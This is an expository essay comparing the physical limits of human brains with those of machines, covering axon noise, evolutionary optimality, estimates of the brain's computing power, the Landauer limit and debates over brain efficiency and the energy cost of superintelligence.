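Making axons thinner would fit more into the same skull, but very thin axons are noisy. An axon carries its signal by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves in its membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat jostles these channels, so they sometimes open by accident. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false pulse in a very thin axon, which has few. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but each would take more energy to open.

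Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated the effect channel by channel. At a diameter of 0.2 micrometres, false pulses appeared about once a second. They became exponentially more common as the axon got thinner, and drowned out communication below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. Even at 0.2 micrometres, the timing of pulses drifted enough over 2 millimetres to destroy about a quarter of the information they carried.

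The local axons of the cortex's main neurons average 0.3 micrometres thick, about three times the workable minimum of about 0.1. Laughlin gave Fox a higher minimum, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. By either estimate, evolution could shrink these axons somewhat, but not tenfold, and bare axons would carry signals more slowly as they shrank.

### What living brains suggest

In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain does, so by Fox's account a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Jon Kaas and colleagues at Vanderbilt University found in 2007 that most primate neurons hardly grow with the brain, so a primate brain twice as heavy holds about twice as many of them. This denser packing is also why humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, whose brains are three times as large. A scaling law applies to one design, and a fairly modest change to the cells can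 produce a design that scales better.

The human brain seems to be an ordinary primate brain made larger. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with its number of neurons. It has more neurons than any other primate brain. Nothing in these measurements suggests that human brains needed a special redesign to reach this size, or that they have reached a physical limit. But the measurements also don't show that doubling the number of neurons again would work, because no primate has that many.

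Differences between people are better evidence, because they show what the brain's present design can do at its present size. A great mathematician's brain runs on about the same 20 watts as anyone else's and fits in a similar skull. Fox describes a 2009 study, led by Martijn van den Heuvel in Utrecht, in which people with more direct connections between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another study of 29 people found that those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. These correlations may not reveal what makes one person cleverer than another. But whatever the cause, it takes little or no extra energy, so limits on size and power leave room for brains that are better than average.

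Genetics also suggests that people could be more intelligent than the smartest people are. Thousands of genetic variants each have a very slight effect on intelligence test scores, and everyone inherits a mixture. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 1,000 such variants, everyone has two copies of each gene, and each copy has an even chance of being the favourable version. A typical person then has about 1,000 favourable copies out of 2,000, and 95% of people have between about 956 and 1,044. The chance of having all 2,000 is one in 2²⁰⁰⁰, so nobody has ever had them all.

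No one knows how much cleverer such a person would be. Small effects that add up within the normal range may stop doing so far outside it, and some of the variants probably have harmful effects elsewhere in the body. But the best combination that chance has produced so far is very unlikely to be the best possible one.

### Ten bits per second

Another limit is the rate at which human behaviour conveys information, which Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

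To test whether finger movement is the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits, so the champion absorbed about 12 bits a second. A record-holder who memorised a shuffled pack of cards absorbed 18 bits a second. The highest rates they collected, for reading and recognising objects, are between 28 and 50 bits a second. By comparison, the eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits a second.

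Unreliable neurons don't explain the gap, since a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second by itself. Zheng and Meister attribute much of it to people thinking about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. One explanation is that brains first evolved to steer an animal through water, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time. Nobody has worked out how the brain's circuits restrict people to one thought at a time.

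Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings behind the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks, but said that counting unconscious control, as in walking, could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The estimate also measures how fast people make choices, not how good those choices are. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves conveys 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion.

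The limit doesn't seem to apply to machines. A language model that writes 50 words a second produces 250 bits a second, by the same calculation used for the typist, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Zheng and Meister point out that when programs play the video game StarCraft against people, the organisers have to slow the programs to a human rate of action to make the match fair.

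### Which limits apply to machines

A signal that travels at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in optical fibre travels at about 2 × 10⁸ metres a second and covers the same distance in 0.75 nanoseconds. That is 20 million times faster, or about 2 million times faster than a signal in the fastest axons. In 15 milliseconds, light in a fibre covers 3,000 kilometres, so a machine as wide as a continent could have no more end-to-end delay than a human brain.

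Distance still matters in machines, because their components are fast as well as their signals. A signal crosses a 300-metre data centre in 1.5 microseconds, 10,000 times quicker than one crosses a brain, but a chip running at a billion cycles a second completes 1,500 cycles in that time. By Cochrane and colleagues' figures, a signal takes about as long to cross a brain as one or two of the brain's pulses last. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data centre is therefore much more spread out than the brain, and keeping parts that communicate often close together helps it for the same reason it helps a brain.

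Machines face far looser limits on size and power than brains do. A data centre 300 metres long, 100 wide and 5 high has the volume of about 100 million human brains. If it draws 100 megawatts, it uses as much power as 5 million of them. Pumps and fans can carry the heat away without taking up room inside the chips, and a data centre is free of the limits that birth and finding food place on a brain. The extra room helps only if the work can be divided up, and some problems are hard to divide.

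Noise affects chips too. Fox reported in 2011 that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres, one boron atom more or less would make them behave unpredictably. Engineers can respond by changing the material or the whole layout, whereas evolution can only modify parts that have been in use for half a billion years. But heat disturbs both transistors and ion channels, and both are subject to the same Landauer limit, which is the least heat that erasing one bit must release at a given temperature.

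## Whether evolved solutions can be improved on

One argument that engineers cannot improve on the brain is that natural selection has worked on neurons for more than half a billion years and would have found any better way of thinking by now. Engineers have worked on electronic computers for less than a century. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives this argument some weight, because evolution has produced systems far more complex than anything people have designed, and doctors often fail even to repair them. The argument should also hold for eyes, wings and leaves, where it can be tested by comparing them with engineers' designs.

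A design can only be optimal for a particular goal, among the designs that certain constraints allow. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, given the available materials, the food supply and the rest of the body. An engineer may have a different goal and different constraints.

Whether an evolved design can be improved also depends on which designs evolution can reach, because evolution moves in small steps and selection removes most steps that make a design worse. Let *g*(*x*) measure how well a design *x* serves the goal. The design is a global optimum if *g*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*y*) for every design *y* that the constraints allow. It is a local optimum if this holds for every *y* that one small change to *x* could produce, even if a very different design is better.

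In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) say the human appendix is probably stuck at a local optimum. Before surgery was available, appendicitis often killed people while they were young, so our ancestors might have done better without an appendix. But a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so every small step towards losing it does harm.

Another of their examples is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. One copy protects against malaria, while two cause a dangerous blood disease. Suppose that people with no copy leave 10% fewer children than people with one, and people with two copies leave 80% fewer. Selection then settles where one gene in nine is the sickle version. About 20% of people are protected, 79% are unprotected and just over 1% have the disease. Everyone would be better off with exactly one copy, but selection can't produce such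 a population, because a quarter of the children of two parents with one copy each inherit two.

### Near the limits of physics

The usual example of biological perfection is the rod, the cell that people see with in the dark. A rod can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues tested whether a whole person can do the same (*Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, 2016). Three men sat in a dark chamber and said which of two brief intervals had contained light. In the 2,420 trials that delivered a single photon, they were right 51.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When they felt confident, they were right 60% of the time, which easily met the standard.

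A score of 51.6% is better than it sounds, because only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. The rest were lost in the apparatus or the eye. Someone who detected every signal and guessed the rest of the time would score 6% plus half of 94%, or 53%. So the rod is as sensitive as a light detector can be, but the eye around it loses much of the light. The retina also discards signals. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* describes one pathway that eliminates almost all responses to single photons, which probably helps prevent false alarms.

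Superconducting detectors now register more than 90% of the photons that reach them. But they have to be cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero, whereas an eye has to work at body temperature, in both starlight and full sun.

For a long time, the bacterium *E. coli* was another favourite example. It swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and delays the next tumble while the concentration of food is rising. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated the limit on how accurately any cell could measure a concentration, given that molecules reach it at random, and concluded that bacteria come close to it. Bialek and Setayeshgar later argued in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that signalling inside cells approaches similar limits.

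Berg and Purcell showed that a cell could in principle measure accurately enough to steer, but not that bacteria measure as accurately as physics allows. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) measured how close they come. They recorded the activity of the enzyme that controls tumbling in single cells, and calculated how much it reveals about whether the food concentration is rising. In shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the information available from the arriving molecules. In steep gradients it carried about 10%, mainly because even a poor sensor does well there. Most of the loss came from noise in the cell's own signalling.

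The ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins from genetic instructions, seems harder to improve on than some other evolved solutions. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, estimates that its energy use is about 100 times the Landauer limit. Silicon computers use ten million to a hundred million times the limit. The ribosome's efficiency doesn't guarantee that the brain as a whole is efficient, and Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, though he doesn't claim to know.

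### Designs an engineer would reject

In the eyes of people and all other vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina, between the lens and the light-sensitive cells. They leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot about ten times as wide as the full moon looks. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have their fibres behind the retina and no blind spot. Turning a vertebrate retina around would take many changes at once, and a half-turned retina would be worse than either arrangement.

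The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the voice box. Its left branch runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and returns up the neck. In a giraffe this route is more than 4 metres long, although the voice box is near the head. In fish, the corresponding nerve passes behind an artery on a short route to the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart sat lower, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each extra centimetre did little harm, and no small mutation could move the nerve to the other side of the artery.

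Neither flaw does much harm, since each eye covers the other's blind spot and giraffes swallow well enough. The inefficiency of photosynthesis is more serious. Crops typically store about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them over a year, and even the theoretical maximum is about 4.6% for most plants and 6% for maize and its relatives. Ordinary solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity. This comparison favors the panels, because plants store their energy as fuel and also build and repair themselves. But using a panel's electricity to split water, at around 70% efficiency, would still store about 14% of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen fuel.

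### Birds against aircraft

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compared animals with aircraft to see how well engineers do relative to evolution. Its albatross figures come from Fernandez (2020), *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*. An albatross averages 12 metres a second over the ground and uses about 50 watts (0.05 kilojoules a second), so it covers 12/0.05 = 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying by its weight, between 5.9 and 12.7 kilograms, gives 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule.

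For the Boeing 747-400, Fernandez (2020) started from 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, at 44 megajoules per kilogram. That is 474 megajoules per kilometre, so a kilojoule moves the plane about 2 millimetres. The plane weighs between 184 and 397 tonnes, depending on its load, so its efficiency is 0.39 to 0.83 kilogram-metres per joule.

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) sets these beside ten other flyers, including a butterfly and a solar-powered drone:

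| | Metres per kilojoule | Kilogram-metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar drone) | 1,490 | 111.7 |

The butterfly wins on distance per unit of energy by a factor of about 200, mostly because it weighs around half a gram. When the measure also accounts for weight, the butterfly loses to the jumbo jet, and the winner depends on which animals and machines are included. In AI Impacts' original comparison, the albatross beat the best machine by a factor of two to eight. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, which put the machines ahead by a factor of 50.

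Physics casts doubt on both victories. In *Planes II*, a chapter of a book on energy, the physicist David MacKay shows that for anything flying at its best speed,

kilogram-metres per joule = (engine efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio) / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and the lift-to-drag ratio depends mainly on shape. Size and weight drop out. MacKay takes an engine efficiency of one third for birds and planes alike. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, the answer is 0.68, comfortably inside the Boeing's range.

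An albatross also has a ratio of about 20, so its score is two to four times what its muscles could achieve alone, and the wind supplies the difference. Even with a perfect motor, the Zephyr would need a ratio of about 1,100, so its score must leave out most of the sunlight it runs on. AI Impacts notes that it left wind and solar gains out of the scores, but without those gains the two winners have no clear lead over a jumbo jet.

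Whether the bird or the plane is better depends on the measure. A 747 cruises at about 250 metres a second, 20 times the albatross's average speed. Cargo makes up about a third of the weight of a fully loaded 747 freighter, some 130 tonnes, while no bird could carry even one passenger. Birds, however, can feed themselves, heal and reproduce, and their maximum range is close to a plane's. MacKay's formula gives a range of about 13,000 kilometres for any bird or plane if fuel makes up nearly half its starting weight, and the records he cites are 11,000 kilometres for a godwit and 16,560 for a 747.

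### When nature can be bettered

Bostrom and Sandberg devised a test for proposals to enhance people with drugs, genes or implants. The test is to ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, and there are examples of each in the brain.

One reason evolved solutions may be open to improvement is that the trade-offs have changed. Food and the birth canal, for instance, limit brains far less than they once did. The demands on the brain have changed too. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten, and writing is only about 5,500 years old. Someone on the savannah had to notice movement at the edge of vision, but an accountant has to ignore it. Having more cortex for symbols and less for smells might have been a handicap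 then but might be an advantage now.

Another answer is that people want something other than reproductive success. Contraception is the clearest example, and mathematics may be another, since more talent for it need not have produced more children. The brain also has many tasks besides thinking that a machine for proving theorems can do without. In *Why a Bigger Brain?*, the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin describe how the brain has to tighten the blood vessels whenever a person stands up. If it signals the muscles slightly too early, the person faints.

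The third answer is that evolution could not produce the better design. Cells build mainly with proteins, which work in water with weak chemical forces, so no animal could grow a fast silicon chip. Evolution may also be stuck at a local optimum, or may not have had enough time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population.

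They add a condition that matters for AI. The lack of a particular means explains a shortcoming only if evolution had no other way to get the same result. Evolution couldn't make silicon chips, which explains why brains don't run at a billion cycles a second, but not why they lack a better learning method, if there is one that neurons could run. Anyone who claims to have such a method needs a different explanation for why evolution didn't produce it, such as that evolution was stuck at a local optimum or that the method serves a goal selection didn't favor.

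The test is also stricter for surgeons than for engineers. A change to a living brain has to work with the rest of the body, and an unexpected side effect may cripple the patient. An engineer building a machine from scratch avoids that danger but doesn't start with a brain that already works.

### The adaptationist reply

Adaptationists, biologists who expect most traits to be good solutions to some problem, reply that apparent flaws often turn out to be useful. The backward retina, for example, puts the light-sensitive cells against a layer of tissue that nourishes them and clears away their waste. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, suggests that bacteria may waste information because they don't need more of it. The top speed at which a cell can climb towards food grows with the square root of its information, so a hundred times more information would allow at most ten times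 the speed. In simulations, an ideal cell was only a few times faster than a real one. (That would still be a large gain if speed were what mattered most.)

*Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) also proposes that selection favoured a simple method that tolerates noise over one that extracts all the available information. *E. coli* sets off in a random direction and adjusts only how long it keeps going, without ever working out which direction the food is in. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in shallow gradients these errors cancel on average. Slime mould cells do choose a direction, and they become less accurate as the signal gets noisier.

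In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their fellow biologists would invent a use for each trait and, when one story failed, invent another. They illustrated the mistake with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Any dome on rounded arches has such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the builders had put up the arches to frame the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection shapes organisms, but wanted biologists to consider by-products, chance and inherited body plans as well.

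Endres's defence is open to this complaint, since bacteria were first said to be nearly perfect at gathering information and are now said to be good at doing without it. But the defence can be tested. If Endres is right, adding noise to the signal should barely slow the cells down, and Endres calls for experiments that vary the noise. Gould and Lewontin's warning applies more strongly to claims that the human mind is optimal, because nobody has said what measurement would count against them.

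### Components, circuits and whole minds

Single components are the evolved solutions most likely to be unimprovable, though only for one job in one material. No cell could respond to less light than a rod does, and axons could not be much thinner without becoming too noisy to use. Rods and ribosomes are also very old and have clear functions. But *E. coli*'s sensors are old and simple too, and measurements showed that they fall short of the physical limit by a factor of about 100.

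Sterling and Laughlin make the best case that the design of neural circuits is an adaptation. Insect and mammal brains have evolved separately for half a billion years, yet they follow the same design rules, so the similarity is unlikely to be an accident. They argue that the rules arise because sending signals takes energy and space. When a neuron fires more often, each pulse carries less information and the axon has to be thicker. Doubling the firing rate quadruples the axon's volume and the energy it needs. Good circuits therefore send only the information that is needed, as slowly as they can, over as little wire as possible.

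This is good evidence that brains use neurons economically, but neurons and silicon have different constraints, so a circuit that suits neurons may not suit silicon. It is also little evidence that the circuits compute the right things. Wolpert presumes that selection has made the brain very energy-efficient, given how much energy it needs, but says that we are "basically clueless" about how it computes and so can't even state the problem precisely.

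The case that evolved solutions are hard to improve on is weakest for whole minds. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person alive, because natural selection never favored skill at long multiplication. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations, which is barely longer than a mutation with a 0.1% reproductive advantage needs to spread through half the population. Many such mutations can spread at once, but a long series in which each builds on the last would need far more time than our species has had.

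## How close the brain comes to the physical limits of computation

The Landauer limit lets us compare the brain's energy efficiency with the best that physics allows. The comparison requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and the available estimates differ by a factor of thousands or more.

### How much computing the brain does

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) described four ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted a number of FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second, that would let a computer with the right software do any mental task the brain can do. This need not be the smallest number that would work, because a cleverer design might need fewer operations than the brain does.

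Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up what neurons do. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when the brain's 10¹¹ neurons should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 operations per neuron per second, which gives the same range. He guesses that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would add little, though he is unsure about learning.

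The functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Two estimates for the retina show how much the result depends on what that job is taken to be. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. Deep networks that predict the retina's output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The retina does more than Moravec assumed (it anticipates motion, for example), but the networks may also use more computation than the task needs. The scaling factor from the retina to the whole brain ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether it is based on weight, neurons, synapses or energy use.

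Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. A network that recognises images uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed. He then had to guess how much of the visual cortex does this job and how much more computing the network would need to do it as well as people. He calls these guesses "very made-up".

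The communication method compares signal traffic in brains and supercomputers, on the assumption that both do about the same amount of computing per unit of traffic. The limit method calculates how many bits the brain could erase with its energy supply.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional: retina as edge and motion detector | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional: deep networks imitating the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
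| Functional: visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication, from supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

A single neuron may also be more complicated than the mechanistic method assumes. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron. Carlsmith notes that their model could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10 billion operations a second for each neuron, which is 10,000 times his highest allowance.

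But imitating a neuron's every pulse may take far more computing than the neuron contributes to thought. The same may be true of the networks that imitate the retina, and this uncertainty explains much of the disagreement between the methods. Some methods estimate the computing needed to copy biological detail, others estimate the computing needed to perform a task, and nobody knows which details the task requires. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

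If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 50 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so the brain would be 35 times more efficient. The brain would be 3,500 times more efficient if it does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but if it does only 10¹³, the chip is about three times more efficient than the brain.

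This comparison makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the energy needed to fetch numbers from memory. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that reading a brain's worth of connection strengths, some 10¹⁵ bits, from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules. Doing that 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A synapse avoids this energy use by storing its strength where it uses it. Machines can reduce the energy per copy by running many copies of a model at once and using each fetched number for all of them.

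### What it costs to erase a bit

The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that total entropy never falls. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. That leaves only one possible state and no entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least *k* ln 2. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the price of one erased bit is therefore

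*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Twenty watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Turning this into a cap on FLOP/s also requires assuming that a computer can replace each of the brain's erasures with no more than one operation. Riedel finds that very likely, because brains discard so much information. For example, when a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

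The brain appears to use far more energy than physics requires. If 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses each second, 20 watts comes to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, about 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Wang attributes only about 3 watts to computing and communication, but even that is 10 million times the minimum. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, put the brain's energy use at about a million times the thermodynamic limit.

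### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks such figures compare the wrong things, partly because a bit that uses only the Landauer minimum energy is too unreliable to be useful. A stored bit is like a ball in one of two dips separated by a hill. Heat jostles the ball, and the chance that it hops to the wrong side is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy needed to cross the hill. If *E* is only the Landauer minimum, *kT* ln 2, that chance is one half. If *E* is 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), about 50 times the minimum, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁶.

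A synapse also does more than flip a bit, because in Cannell's account it multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, as an artificial unit multiplies an input by a weight. The result is analog, meaning it is represented by a physical quantity, here the number of charged atoms that cross the cell's membrane. With *N* particles, this number varies at random by about √*N*, so only about √*N* levels are distinguishable. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, which takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's figure, which allows for unreliable carriers, is about 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about half a million times the Landauer limit, and 10¹⁴ multiplications a second use 0.16 watts.

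Wiring requires even more energy. Cannell calculates that an ordinary wire or axon must lose around 10⁻¹⁹ joules for every bit it carries one nanometre. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, so if the average stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs about 1 watt. Adding the multiplications brings the total to a little over 1 watt, while Cannell takes the brain to run on 10. The brain would then use no more than about ten times the power of the best possible machine of its size and kind.

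The measurements that Cannell cites put the average synapse in one brain region nearer 5 bits than the assumed 8. Each bit of precision quadruples the number of particles, so 5 bits would take a sixty-fourth as many. But the answer would hardly change, because wiring accounts for most of the total. The argument depends much more on whether signals have to lose energy as they travel.

Cannell limits the claim to conventional, irreversible computers, which erase bits as they run. All commercial computers are of this kind, and Cannell argues that brains are too. The claim is also about hardware, and *Brain Efficiency* does not directly address how well the brain's learned software suits the tasks that matter. Cannell believes that the software is reasonably efficient too, but calls that argument "softer and less quantitative".

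### The replies

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the physics step by step. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover much of that energy when it erases the bit, and only *kT* ln 2 must be lost as heat. A machine also does not need many particles to multiply. A digital multiplier that takes in two 8-bit numbers and discards them erases 16 bits, which dissipates at least 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands for Cannell's synapse. Moving a bit does not require erasing it, so a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without dissipating energy.

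Cannell answered that conventional computers cannot recover the energy. Light could carry signals with little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too long for the short connections that fill a chip. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, need extreme cold. The critic pointed out that some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that both problems are engineering obstacles an inventor may get around, whereas nobody expects to get around thermodynamics. Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation", which is what he had meant.

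That concession matters because reversible computers are possible in principle. They would keep enough information to run each step backwards, and so erase almost nothing. Riedel says that a known method makes long computations at worst two or three times slower. The method isn't worth using on today's chips, which waste thousands of *kT* on every operation for other reasons. Cannell thinks that almost nobody is working on reversible machines and that they may never be practical.

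In 2023 someone offered $250 to anyone who would check Cannell's calculations, and Cannell offered to match it. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be near a physical limit when each signal releases about 10,000 molecules and lets thousands of ions through the membrane, all of which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a number, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing all this takes many particles.

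Another participant objected that Cannell had confused the computing needed to model a synapse with the computing the synapse does. If thinking could be done with operations much cruder than an 8-bit multiplication, the brain is wasteful however efficiently it multiplies. This objection is more fundamental than the dispute over recovered energy, because it would hold even if every computer were irreversible. Cannell's evidence that the precision is needed comes mostly from artificial networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn. That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show that the brain's circuits are a good way to think.

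Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computing is anywhere near the Landauer limit. Most activity in a cell generates heat without contributing to computing, and some biological systems use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits. Wolpert also doubts that neurons come close to the limit. Neither physicist was answering Cannell, who compares the brain with a stricter standard than they do. Cannell grants that exotic machines could be far more efficient, and his critics do not claim that anyone can build one now. He and his critics still disagree about how soon engineers might get past the limits of ordinary wiring and how much of a synapse's work thinking requires.

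### From efficiency to capability

Even if Cannell is right about all of this, engineers can still give a machine far more energy than a brain gets. By his figures, an artificial brain that draws 10 watts at the speed of a human one would draw 10 megawatts at a million times the speed. A data centre can supply that much. The machine would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, using the same 88 kilowatt-hours that a 10-watt brain uses in a year. If it were packed into a skull, it would be hotter than the surface of the sun, so engineers would have to spread it out, and the longer wires would slow it down and use more energy.

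Byrnes made a similar point about money. A server that did a brain's work on a thousand times the brain's power would use 20 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage in most of the United States. Cannell replied that the world's entire output of electricity, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such servers. That is still far more than the number of scientists alive. (What an efficient brain would mean for the speed of AI progress is a separate matter.)

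Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the arithmetic behind the claim in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that superintelligence on present-day chips would need too much energy:

power needed = *E* × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *E* is the brain's power, 12 watts, and *f* is how many times less efficient chips are than brains. *G* is the number of people whose combined thinking the machine must match. Stiefel and Coggan set it at 8 million, assuming that 1% of humanity spends 10% of its time planning for the rest. The last factor, *s*, is how many times over the machine must outdo those people. Stiefel and Coggan set it at 3 because a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With *f* at 2.7 × 10¹⁴, the machine would need 7.8 × 10²² watts, over 400,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In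 a more optimistic case, where the machine has to beat only one person and is a thousand times more efficient, it would need about 10¹³ watts, roughly eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan's estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons for one second took 270 kilowatts and a little over 8 hours. Eight hours is about 29,000 seconds, so the simulation ran about 3 × 10⁴ times slower than real time, but Stiefel and Coggan use 3 × 10⁵. The other component of *f*, the ratio of the simulation's power to the brain's, is also too large. They calculate that a simulation scaled up to a human brain would need 2.7 gigawatts, which is 225 million times the brain's 12 watts, but they use 900 million. Correcting both errors makes *f*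 about 40 times smaller. The optimistic case then needs around 230 gigawatts, which is a fifth of American capacity rather than eight times that capacity.

The choice of simulation is a bigger problem than the slips. Blue Brain models molecules, ion channels and the shapes of cells to study them, but a machine built to think doesn't need to model them. At the project's stated computing speed, simulating a human brain this way in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. That is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate. It is also about 60 times the number of bits that a 20-watt brain could erase in a second, so the brain itself can hardly be doing that much ordinary arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan answer that there are no shortcuts and that any machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computation as the brain, but they assume this without showing it.

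If an H100's 700 watts were enough to do one brain's work, the same equation, still with 8 million people and a factor of 3, would give 17 gigawatts, or about 1.4% of American capacity. Memory and cooling would raise the figure, and with Byrnes's 20-kilowatt servers it would be 480 gigawatts. Supplying that much power would be a serious constraint on a machine meant to replace 8 million planners several times over, but a machine could be superintelligent without replacing them.

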